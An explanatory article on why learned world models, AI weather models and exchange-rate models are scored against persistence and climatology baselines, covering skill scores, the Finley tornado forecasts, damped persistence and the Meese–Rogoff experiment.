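# Testing learned world models against persistence baselines

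## What is a persistence baseline, and why do world models need one?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an AI agent will observe next, usually from its past observations and the action it is about to take. A persistence baseline is the score of a forecast that simply repeats the last observation. Most environments change little from one moment to the next, so this forecast often scores very well. A world model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without a persistence baseline measured on the same data in the same way.

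The idea behind world models is older than machine learning. In 1943 the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain holds small-scale models of outside reality and rehearses events in them. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea in deep learning, with an agent that could practise a game inside a learned simulation, or "dream", of it. By late 2026 makers of video generators, robots and game engines had all put world models on their roadmaps, according to *世界模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily). Google DeepMind released a general-purpose world model, Genie 4, on October 27 of that year.

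The term "world model" has become less precise as it has grown popular. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). In the same article, Yann LeCun, another prominent advocate, defines a world model more narrowly as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". LeCun's definition is more useful here because we can compare predicted consequences with what actually happened.

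### What agents use a world model for

Planning is the most direct use of a world model. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave simulated agents a picture of a goal, such as a T-shaped block in a particular position, and had them search for actions that would lead there. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe such a search for their small model, LeWM. The planner samples 300 candidate action sequences, uses the model to predict where each one ends, keeps the 30 predicted to end nearest the goal, and samples again around those. On the block-pushing task it repeats this up to 30 times, for up to 9,000 predictions per plan. Some planners then carry out only the first step of the best plan, observe again and replan, as *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes for an architecture that LeCun proposed.

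A world model can also replace the environment during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used a fixed set of recordings to teach an agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent improved by trial and error inside the world model and didn't play the real game while it learned. This approach is appealing for robotics because a half-trained robot can do damage when it practices in the real world.

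A more modest use is to check an action before taking it. The world model in *ICPRL* (2026), a system for physical puzzles, takes an observation and a proposed action and returns the probability that the action will succeed, along with a prediction in words. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, extends the idea to whole plans. An agent can simulate a plan and check that it follows the rules of the environment before committing to it.

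All of these uses need a forecast that changes with the action. If the predictor only copied the current state, each of those 9,000 imagined futures would end where it began, at the same distance from the goal, and the planner would have no basis for ranking the plans. The forecast would be useless for planning, even though it would be extremely accurate in an environment that changes slowly enough.

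### How a prediction becomes a score

Many world models do not predict images directly. An encoder first turns each observation into a latent, a vector or grid of vectors that represents the observation in compressed form. A predictor then forecasts the next latent. Maes and colleagues write the two parts as

z_t = enc(o_t)  and  ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t),

where o_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the action, z_t is the latent, and the hat marks a prediction. LeWM turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into one vector of 192 numbers. DINO-WM keeps a grid instead, with one vector for each of 196 patches of the image, and takes its encoder ready-made from an earlier vision model, DINOv2. Researchers call models of this family joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

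The easiest test of a predictor is one-step, teacher-forced evaluation. The predictor receives the latents of real observations and forecasts one step. The predictor then receives the real next observation, however wrong its forecast was, before it forecasts again. The term "teacher forcing" comes from training, and *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) uses it to mean giving the model only true states as input.

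An open-loop rollout is a harder test than one-step prediction. The model receives real data only at the start and then takes its own predictions as input, so an early error carries into every later step. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) identify this compounding of error as one reason why models that predict in many fine-grained steps struggle to plan far ahead. Planners depend on rollouts, but a model with a good one-step score can still produce poor rollouts. Chu and colleagues treat the two as separate levels of capability for this reason.

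The horizon is how far ahead a prediction reaches. The number of steps alone does not determine it, because step length can vary between papers and even between parts of one model. LeWM has a frame skip of five, so its predictor advances five simulator timesteps at once and a five-step plan covers 25 timesteps. Zhang and colleagues stack several predictors, and a step at each level spans twice as many timesteps as a step at the level below.

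Once there is a prediction to compare with the truth, a handful of measures cover most of what researchers report:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the predicted latent and the true one. Zero is perfect, and the scale depends on the encoder.
- Variance explained, or R², is 1 − A/S. Here A is the model's mean squared error and S is the error of a forecast that always answers with the average latent. A perfect model scores 1 and the constant answer scores 0. There is no lower limit.
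- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction scores 0.
- SSIM (structural similarity index) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, region by region. A perfect prediction scores 1.
- Exact match, for models that predict text, is the share of predictions that agree with the true next text in every character.

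LPIPS and SSIM compare images, so a model that predicts latents must first use a decoder to turn its prediction into an image.

Each of these metrics measures how close a prediction came to the next observation. None accounts for how far that observation was from the previous one, so a forecast that tracked a large change can get the same score as one made when almost nothing changed.

### Why copying scores so well

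When a cup slides across a table at 10 centimetres a second, it moves about 3 millimetres between frames of a video shot at 30 frames a second, and the table and the wall behind it stay still. Copying the last frame as the prediction for the next one therefore gets nearly every pixel right. If the camera records only one frame every two seconds, the cup moves 20 centimetres between frames and the copy puts it in the wrong place, even though its motion is no harder to understand.

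Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, put this into a formula. Their name for the score that copying gets is the persistence floor. For R² the floor is 1 − B/S, where B is the mean squared distance between one latent and the next. Assume that the average and the spread of the latents stay the same over time. Expanding the square then gives the spread of the earlier latent, plus the spread of the later one, minus twice the amount by which they vary together. Both spreads equal S. The shared variation equals ρS, where ρ (the autocorrelation) is the correlation between a latent and its successor. So

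B = S + S − 2ρS = 2S(1 − ρ),  and  floor = 1 − B/S = 2ρ − 1.

Copying explains 98% of the variance when ρ is 0.99, 80% when ρ is 0.9, and none when ρ is 0.5. Below 0.5, copying does worse than always guessing the average. The formula doesn't depend on the predictor, so anyone with a fixed encoder and the data can measure the floor before training a predictor.

Dense sampling and short horizons both raise the persistence baseline's score. A model that predicts h steps ahead, with f timesteps per step, has to beat a copy that is h × f timesteps old, and the correlation ρ tends to be higher when the copy is more recent. How quickly ρ falls with age depends on the data, so the baseline has to be measured separately at each horizon. For example, Surazhsky and colleagues cite force forecasts by Tan and colleagues in which copying scored 0.65 one step ahead and 0.24 four steps ahead. If the correlation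 had shrunk by the same factor at every step, copying would have scored below zero at four steps.

### A model that explained 97.94% of the variance

Surazhsky and colleagues first encountered the problem in their own world model for a simulated navigation task. The agent senses its surroundings through a 32-ray depth scan, along with the state of its own body. The model predicts the scan's latent and the body state one step, or five simulator timesteps, ahead. In one measurement, the predictor explained 97.94% of the variance of its target, but copying the previous latent explained 99.62%.

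The difference looks like less than two percentage points. That is the wrong way to look at it, because what matters is how much each forecast left unexplained:

- the model: 100 − 97.94 = 2.06%
- copying: 100 − 99.62 = 0.38%

Both figures are squared errors divided by the same total variance S, so we can compare the errors directly. The trained predictor's squared error was about 5.4 times (2.06 / 0.38) that of a forecast that involved no learning.

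How can such a poor forecast explain almost 98% of anything? The answer lies in what R² uses for comparison. In a navigation task the average latent blends scans from all over the map. A forecast that merely puts the agent roughly where it already is will beat that blend by a wide margin. The previous scan is a far more demanding rival, and R² leaves it out. (Weather forecasters solved this long ago by dividing by the error of copying instead, which gives a measure they call skill.)

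Raising the pass mark does not help much. Two other versions of the navigation model differed only in how many pieces the encoder split the observation into. With one piece, the model explained 86.87% of the variance and copying explained 27.91%, so the model's squared error was less than a fifth of the error from copying. With four pieces, the model explained 93.76% and copying explained 98.86%, so the model's squared error was about five and a half times the error from copying. With a pass mark of 90%, the four-piece version would pass even though it did worse than copying, while the one-piece version would fail despite doing better than copying.

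These runs come from unreleased code, and none of Surazhsky and colleagues' main claims depend on them. The failure was also not typical. Of 197 measurements on the navigation model, 18 passed a 50% threshold but did worse than copying. The example therefore doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere, but it does show that a predictor can score near 98% and still do worse than copying.

### Three ways to earn a high score

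*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) separates three factors that can produce a high score: how well the encoder captures the scene, how little the scene changes over the horizon, and how much of that change the predictor correctly predicts. People who report such a score usually mean it as a measure of the third factor, but it combines all three.

The encoder's effect on the persistence baseline is the easiest to overlook. In LeWM, the encoder and predictor learn together, and the training loss rewards the encoder for producing latents that are easy to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder would map every image to the same vector, so the prediction error would be zero but the latents would contain no information about the images. Maes and colleagues prevent this with an extra loss term that keeps the latents spread out. Losing some information can be useful,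 though. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues found that the higher levels of their model kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail of its legs, which move many times faster. That is sensible if the goal is to reach a place, but a latent without the fast-moving parts may also be easier to predict by copying the previous one.

A scene that hardly changes is easy to forecast, both for a large neural network and for a single line of code that repeats its input.

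An agent needs to anticipate what happens next in order to plan. If a cup is near the edge and a hand is about to push it, the agent needs to predict that the cup will fall. A predictor that has simply learned to return its input can't do this, but the model can still have healthy, varied latents and satisfy every loss term that guards against collapse, because those terms constrain the encoder and leave the predictor free. Surazhsky and colleagues point out that only a comparison with copying will reveal this failure.

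A good world model should copy most of the last frame, because most of the next frame is the same. If a cup moves in front of a wall, the model should change the cup's position and leave the wall where it was. A high persistence baseline is therefore not a flaw in the model, but it narrows the range in which the model can improve on copying. In the navigation example, that range was 99.62% to 100%. Comparing a reported accuracy with the accuracy of copying alone shows how much of it comes from predicting change.

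## How do weather forecasters measure skill over persistence?

Weather forecasters measure a model's skill as the fraction by which it reduces the error of a simple reference forecast, such as persistence or the long-run average. The practice grew out of an argument in 1884 over tornado forecasts that were more than 96% accurate, but less accurate than forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been.

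### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He used the day's weather maps to judge whether conditions in each district favoured a tornado, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines three months of results into one table:

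| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley correctly forecast 28 occasions with tornadoes and 2,680 without, so he was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%, making 51 mistakes instead of Finley's 95.

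Finley's forecasts still had some value. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and fewer than 1% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so he clearly had some ability to tell dangerous days from safe ones. The percentage correct barely reflects this because it gives equal weight to correct forecasts of tornadoes and of quiet days, and Finley had almost a hundred times as many correct forecasts of quiet days. His results also varied considerably by month. In March he made 44 mistakes, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced 13. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, he made 8 mistakes, compared with 14 for always forecasting "no tornado".

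Gilbert looked for a score that would give no credit for the easy cases. He began by leaving out the 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts and dividing the hits by all the occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred:

28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228.

Gilbert wasn't satisfied with this, because a guesser would score higher wherever tornadoes were more common. He therefore estimated how many hits Finley would have had by luck. Finley forecast a tornado on 100 of 2,803 occasions and tornadoes occurred on 51, so forecasts unrelated to the weather would have produced about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from the top and the bottom:

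(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

On this scale a perfect forecaster scores 1. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and so does saying "no tornado" every time. Forecasters still use the formula, mostly for rain, under the later name of equitable threat score. (The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed a different correction the same year, which gave Finley 0.523.)

A forecast can lack skill without being a random guess. In 1889 Clayton, another participant in the debate, argued that forecasts become valuable only once they beat what anyone could achieve by stating well-known facts about the local climate. Two years later he added that success rates are higher when the weather is settled. Hazen, a critic of Gilbert's method, wrote in 1892 that "one who foresees the changes best will make the best forecasts". Forecasters now apply Clayton's first point by comparing forecasts with climatology,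 the long-run average for the place. His second point and Hazen's remark amount to a case for measuring forecasts against persistence.

### The skill score

The forecast verification guide hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, separates two words that people often use interchangeably. Accuracy is how closely forecasts agree with what happened. Skill is accuracy relative to some unskilled reference forecast. The general formula, which *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* credits to Murphy and Daan (1985), works with any measure of accuracy:

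skill = (forecast's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score).

The skill score divides the forecast's improvement over the reference by the largest improvement possible. With percentage correct as the measure and "no tornado" every time as the reference, Finley's skill is (96.61 − 98.18) / (100 − 98.18), or about −0.86.

For mean squared error (MSE) a perfect score is zero, and the formula becomes simpler:

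skill = (MSE − MSE_ref) / (0 − MSE_ref) = 1 − MSE / MSE_ref.

A skill of 0.3 means that the model's squared error is 70% of the reference's. Skill has no lower limit. The navigation predictor's squared error is 5.4 times that of copying, so its skill against persistence is 1 − 5.4 = −4.4. Its variance explained, 0.98, is also a skill score, with the average as the reference.

Hydrologists have a separate name for each version. Surazhsky and colleagues note that the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard score for river flow models, is the version with the average flow as its reference. The persistence index uses the last measured flow instead. A large river's flow changes slowly from hour to hour, so a model can have an excellent Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency but a persistence index below zero.

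### Correlation, spread and bias

In 1988 Allan Murphy, the later historian of the Finley affair, showed how to split skill against climatology into parts that have different causes. Suppose the observations have average x̄ and standard deviation s_x, the forecasts have average f̄ and standard deviation s_f, and r is the correlation between the two. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the error:

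MSE = (f̄ − x̄)² + s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x.

A forecast that always gives the average has a mean squared error of s_x². Dividing by this, and writing k for s_f / s_x and b for (f̄ − x̄) / s_x, gives

skill = 1 − MSE / s_x² = 2rk − k² − b² = r² − (r − k)² − b².

The first term, r², is the most skill that forecasts with this correlation can have. The second penalizes forecasts that fluctuate by the wrong amount, and the third penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average. A forecaster can remove both penalties afterwards by rescaling and shifting the forecasts, but only better information will raise r.

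The amplitude penalty disappears when k equals r, so the best forecasts fluctuate less than the weather does. Forecasts that fluctuate as much as the weather have k = 1, and without bias their skill is r² − (r − 1)² = 2r − 1, which is positive only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. The World Meteorological Organization makes the same point in its rules for seasonal forecasts, *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, and asks forecasting centres to report the correlation, spread and bias terms with the overall score.

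### When the average beats copying

Persistence is a forecast, so Murphy's formula applies to it. If the average and spread of the target stay the same over time, persistence has b = 0 and k = 1, and r is the autocorrelation ρ at that horizon. The formula then gives the persistence floor derived earlier, 2ρ − 1, which is below zero, the score for always forecasting the average, when ρ is under 0.5.

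Copying pays the full amplitude penalty because it assumes that today's unusual value will last. If we shrink the last departure from the average by a factor w, the skill becomes 2ρw − w², which is highest when w = ρ. The best forecast of this kind is

average + ρ × (last value − average) = ρ × last value + (1 − ρ) × average,

and its skill is ρ². If the average temperature is 20°C, today is 26°C and ρ is 0.5, it predicts 23°C. Meteorologists call this damped persistence. It is a weighted mean of persistence and climatology, and it explains at least as much variance as either of them at every value of ρ:

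| Autocorrelation ρ | Average | Copying, 2ρ − 1 | Best combination, ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.9604 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3844 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.09 |

The combination beats copying by exactly (1 − ρ)², which is negligible at 0.98 and large at 0.5.

When Murphy (1992) set out these points in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when each reference is more accurate and that the combination is more accurate than both. Yet Murphy found that this had had little effect on how they scored forecasts. They generally agreed that the reference should be the most accurate naive forecast available, so they should have been using the combination, which would have lowered their skill scores.

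In the navigation runs described earlier, how much the stricter reference matters depends on the encoder. With four pieces, copying's score implies a ρ of about 0.994, and the combination would do no better to two decimal places. With one piece, copying explains 28%, which implies a ρ of about 0.64, so the combination would explain about 41% if the latents were stationary. The one-piece model's skill would then fall from 0.82 against copying to 0.78 against the combination. That model beats both references, but a weaker one might beat only copying.

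A weaker model might even owe all of its skill to damping. The squared error of the combination is 1 − ρ² times the variance and that of copying is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance, so the combination's own skill against copying is

1 − (1 − ρ²) / (2(1 − ρ)) = (1 − ρ) / 2.

At a ρ of 0.5, damping removes 25% of copying's squared error. Training a network to minimise squared error pushes it towards damping whether or not it learns anything else, so it could achieve this gain without learning what moves or why. At a ρ of 0.98, damping removes only 1% of the error. A small gain over copying is therefore stronger evidence that the network has learned more than damping when the data changes slowly than when it changes fast.

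*Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* never recommends plain persistence as a reference for squared-error scores, since "persistence is easily surpassed in this framework". It suggests damped persistence as an additional reference, with ρ estimated from years other than the one being forecast. The exception is seasonal forecasts outside the tropics, where year-to-year variability changes too much between seasons for the assumption of a constant spread to hold.

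A reference forecast can use more than one past value. In *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, Knaff and Landsea (1997) built one for El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. Their statistical scheme, ENSO–CLIPER, combines persistence, the recent month-to-month trend and climatology, and they deliberately left out physics. Landsea and Knaff (2000) compared it with twelve models, some physical simulations and others statistical, that had issued real-time forecasts of the very strong El Niño of 1997–98.

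At a lead of zero to two months, none of the models had a lower error than ENSO–CLIPER. Six to eight months ahead, some beat it at predicting the event's onset or its decay, but none beat it at both. No forecast made six to eleven months ahead, including ENSO–CLIPER's, reached even half the height of the peak. One El Niño is a very small sample, but the short-lead result is a reason for caution when testing world models one step ahead, because recent observations are most informative at short leads and even a model that simulates the ocean may add nothing to them.

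### Skill that comes from varying averages

Climatology works as a reference only if it is the right average for the place and the season. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, explain why with an imaginary planet that has two small islands and unpredictable weather. Each island has its own average temperature, and each day's temperature is a random draw around that average. The forecasts are also random draws around the island's average, unrelated to the actual weather, so they have no skill.

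Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. One of their measures was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). When they pooled data from two islands, the forecasts showed positive skill, which grew as the difference between the islands' average temperatures increased.

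Suppose one island's average temperature is one standard deviation above zero and the other's is one below. The temperature then exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. A forecaster who gives each island its own percentage every day has a Brier score of about 0.133. Across both islands, the temperature exceeds zero half the time, so a reference forecast computed from the pooled data is 50% everywhere and scores 0.25. The forecaster's apparent skill is 1 − 0.133 / 0.25 = 0.47, and all of it comes from knowing which island is warmer.

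The effect is large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day. Pooling all locations across the country gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415. When they sorted locations into six groups by how often it rains that much, scored each group separately and averaged the results, they got about 0.28.

Pooling also gives some places more weight than others. In a second experiment with the islands, the forecasts for one island had no skill and those for the other were good. When Hamill and Juras made the second island's temperatures more variable, that island's score rose only from 0.42 to 0.53, but the combined score rose from 0.19 to 0.50. The event they were scoring had become much more common on that island, which now accounted for over 98% of the hits.

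Seasons can inflate skill in the same way. *WeatherBench* (2020), an early benchmark for AI weather models, reports the typical error of three simple forecasts of the air temperature near the ground, as root mean squared error (RMSE) in degrees:

| Simple forecast | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the current temperature | 3.00 | 3.27 |
| Average for the time of year, by week | 3.19 | 3.19 |
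| Average for the whole year | 6.07 | 6.07 |

Using today's temperature as the forecast for three days ahead has a skill of 1 − (3.00 / 6.07)² = 0.76 against the whole-year average. Against the weekly average, its skill is only 0.12, and it falls to −0.05 by day five. Most of the apparent skill against the whole-year average came from the season, because a temperature copied in January is already a winter temperature. How soon the weekly average catches up with copying also depends on the variable. For pressure patterns and temperatures higher in the atmosphere, it does so between the first and second day.

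R² for a world model has the same weakness if the test data come from several rooms or maps and the reference is one average over all of them. If 90% of the variance lies between rooms, a forecast that only recognises the room and predicts its average gets an R² of 0.9. Skill measured against copying avoids this problem because the copied observation comes from the same room as the target. Rooms are still weighted unequally, however, since those where most changes happen contribute most of the squared error.

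Hamill and Juras recommend either scoring groups with similar averages separately or choosing events that are equally common everywhere, such as a temperature in the top tenth for its location. Small groups make the scores noisy, though. An average calculated from a few test cases fits those cases too well, which makes the reference look better and the model worse than they should. Whatever the method, Hamill and Juras advise first checking that a climatology forecast scores zero.

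Solar forecasters build the sun's predictable daily path into the reference forecast, which they call smart persistence. Suppose a cloudless sky would deliver 600 watts per square metre at ten in the morning and 800 at noon, and a solar panel's sensor measures 300 at ten, half the cloudless value. Plain persistence predicts 300 for noon, while smart persistence assumes the fraction stays at half and predicts 400. A solar model that beats plain persistence may have learned only the sun's daily path, which smart persistence already includes. Seasonal forecasters do something similar when they carry forward the departure from the seasonal average instead of the temperature itself.

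### Scoring AI weather models

AI weather models are similar to world models without actions. Many of them forecast the atmosphere by open-loop rollout, several hours at a time. They have improved so quickly that beating persistence a few days ahead is no longer much of an achievement.

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) compared such models over the whole of 2020. Its climatology forecast is specific to each location, day of the year and time of day, which prevents most of the seasonal inflation described above. The main comparison is with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is much stronger than climatology. The scorecards give each model's error as a percentage above or below that of HRES.

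ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. Rasp and colleagues included the average of these forecasts, which is blurrier than any real weather map. This average had a lower RMSE than HRES after about two days for pressure and temperature, and after about 12 hours for wind and humidity. The leading AI models of the time beat the ensemble average for the first three to six days and then fell behind.

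Murphy's formula shows why blurring a forecast improves its skill. A single detailed forecast fluctuates as much as the weather at every lead time, so its skill is about 2r − 1, where r is its correlation with the outcome, which falls with lead time. Averaging an ensemble damps the forecast by cancelling the features on which its members disagree, and this moves its skill closer to r². WeatherBench 2 also reports the correlation between forecast and observed departures from climatology. ECMWF regards the forecast positions of large weather systems as no longer useful once this correlation falls below 0.6. At 0.6, an unbiased forecast with full fluctuations has a skill of 0.2 and a properly damped one has a skill of 0.36, although both contain the same information.

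AI models can learn to blur during training if they train on squared error, whereas physical models can't. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, set out to remove this advantage. They convert each model's forecasts into probability distributions with the same statistical method and then score the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

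CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E is the average over draws. A lower CRPS is better, and for a single-value forecast it equals the absolute error. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues scored four forecasts that contained the same information on different scales. Their RMSEs ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but after conversion all four scored 3.52. On the WeatherBench 2 data, the AI model GraphCast still beat HRES under this method, so its lead did not come only from blurring. The method can also express CRPS as skill against climatology, and Gneiting and colleagues repeat Hamill and Juras's warning about pooled averages.

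Newer tests compare AI models with one another as well as with physical forecasts. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a near-real-time trial of a Google model from July 1 to August 11, 2026, scored mainly with CRPS. The model beat ECMWF's AI ensemble on most variables and lead times, and its wind forecasts were 5% better than the baselines when checked against weather stations. The trial lasted only six weeks, and the paper cautions against reading much into the smaller differences.

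A model with a good average score can still forecast rare weather poorly. Earlier work found that single-valued AI forecasts failed to extrapolate to record-breaking conditions. *Beyond the record* (2026) therefore tests how well four AI ensembles forecast the temperature and wind records of 2022 two to ten days ahead. It scores the predicted probability of each record separately from its predicted severity.

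Climatology becomes hard to beat again at longer lead times. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, reports that AI models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than climatology after about 10 days. By then the starting state helps little in predicting the outcome, and a forecast that still varies as much as real weather will have negative skill relative to climatology once its correlation with the outcome drops below 0.5.

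The limit varies with the target. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested forecasts of when the monsoon rains would begin in India. At leads of 1 to 15 days, most models had smaller average errors than climatology and missed fewer onsets. At 16 to 30 days, most were about as accurate as climatology or worse, although ECMWF's physical model and the AI model GenCast kept some skill for about three weeks. The models also appeared more skilful in a longer test period that included 1965–1978, because climatology did worse in those years. A skill score can rise without the model improving, so it is safest to read it alongside the reference's error.

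## What has economics learned from the random walk?

Economists learned from exchange rates in the early 1980s that a model can fit past data well and still forecast no better than "no change". They have since developed scores and statistical tests that compare a forecast directly with persistence.

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step:

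y_{t+1} = y_t + ε_{t+1}.

The steps of a random walk average zero, so the best forecast of any future value is the current value. Economists call this persistence forecast the naive, no-change or random-walk forecast.

### The Meese–Rogoff experiment

By the late 1970s, economists had several models that explained exchange rates by economic conditions and fitted past data reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested whether these models could also forecast. The paper used the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen and the pound, and a trade-weighted average against ten currencies.

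Their three economic models are versions of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅B + a₆B\* + u.

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation, B is the cumulative trade balance and u is an error. An asterisk marks the foreign country. The Frenkel–Bilson model leaves out the inflation and trade terms, the Dornbusch–Frankel model adds the inflation term because it assumes prices adjust slowly, and the Hooper–Morton model includes every term. Meese and Rogoff also tried six techniques that forecast the exchange rate from its own past values, and a vector autoregression, which uses past values of all the variables.

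The data were monthly and began in March 1973, when the major currencies started to float. Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on the data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added December's data, re-estimated the models and made new forecasts, and repeated this each month through June 1981.

The economic models need future values of the money supply, income and the other inputs. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the values that actually occurred, which no real forecaster could have known, so poor forecasts of the inputs could not explain any failure.

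In the main comparison, none of the economic or statistical models had a lower root mean squared error (RMSE) than the no-change forecast at any horizon. The table shows the errors, roughly in per cent, from a variant in which price levels replaced the money supplies. For each exchange rate and horizon, it gives the error of the most accurate of the three economic models. This favours the models, because a forecaster wouldn't have known in advance which one to pick.

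| Exchange rate | No change, 1 month | Best model, 1 month | No change, 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

For the pound at twelve months, the best model's skill against persistence is 1 − (12.28 / 9.96)² = −0.52. The models did worse than persistence even though the persistence forecast was itself inaccurate, with a typical error of 18% for the yen after a year.

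Meese and Rogoff tried many other versions and found a few exceptions. The largest among the economic models was for the yen/mark rate at twelve months, where the Dornbusch–Frankel model had an error of 16.0% and the no-change forecast had an error of 19.4%. The same model did no better than the no-change forecast for the pound/yen and pound/mark rates. One statistical technique beat the no-change forecast by a wider margin for the dollar/yen rate at twelve months, but none of the techniques beat it at any horizon for the dollar/mark rate. With so many combinations of model, currency and horizon, we should expect a few wins by luck.

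One reason a model with better information can lose to a no-change forecast is that the no-change forecast has nothing to estimate. Even if exchange rates depart slightly from a random walk, a model has to estimate the departure from a few years of monthly data, and errors in its coefficients can add more to the forecast error than modelling the departure removes. Estimation error can't be the whole explanation, though, because in a companion paper Meese and Rogoff took the coefficients from economic theory instead of estimating them, and the models still lost at every horizon under twelve months. They suspected that the relationships had shifted with the oil shocks, or that the equations for money demand were wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

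### Later attempts to beat "no change"

*Was It Real?* (1985) repeated the comparison with a new test that allows for overlapping forecasts, and found that the models did "somewhat less badly". Barbara Rossi surveyed the field in 2013 and found that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, horizon, period, model and method of evaluation. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell report that she also concluded that models based on the Taylor rule do better than several alternatives. The Taylor rule describes how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and economic output.

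Some models that appear to beat the naive forecast owe their accuracy to persistence. *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024) cites an argument by Moosa and Burns that many claims to beat the naive forecast involve adding dynamics to a model without proper statistical checks. For example, a model that takes the previous exchange rate as an input can put nearly all its weight on that input and get most of the accuracy of copying, even if its economic variables contribute nothing.

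A model can also appear to beat a no-change forecast because the forecast repeats the wrong value. Many exchange-rate series record monthly averages, and a no-change forecast can repeat either last month's average or the rate on its last day. If the daily rate is a random walk, last month's average is already out of date by the end of the month. The squared error of repeating it is about two-thirds of the variance of the rate's change over a month. Repeating the last day's rate cuts this to about one-third, so a model with access to daily data could show a skill of 0.5 against the monthly-average baseline just by repeating that rate.

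The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025) shows that, for trade-weighted rates, the forecast from monthly averages was much less accurate than the one from end-of-month rates. This casts doubt on earlier studies that used the monthly averages. At one month ahead, the end-of-month forecast correctly predicted the direction of change about 20 percentage points more often than a coin flip. Ordinary two-currency rates still behaved like random walks when end-of-month data were used, while inflation-adjusted and trade-weighted rates were more predictable.

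The no-change forecast isn't always the hardest naive forecast to beat, either. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) compares methods on monthly exchange rates from 1999 to 2023. The no-change forecast was among the least accurate, along with two machine-learning methods. The most accurate were simple autoregressions that predict each month's change from the previous month's, with the coefficient shrunk to limit estimation error. Averaging daily rates into monthly ones would make successive changes correlated in this way, so choosing a baseline requires knowing how the series was recorded.

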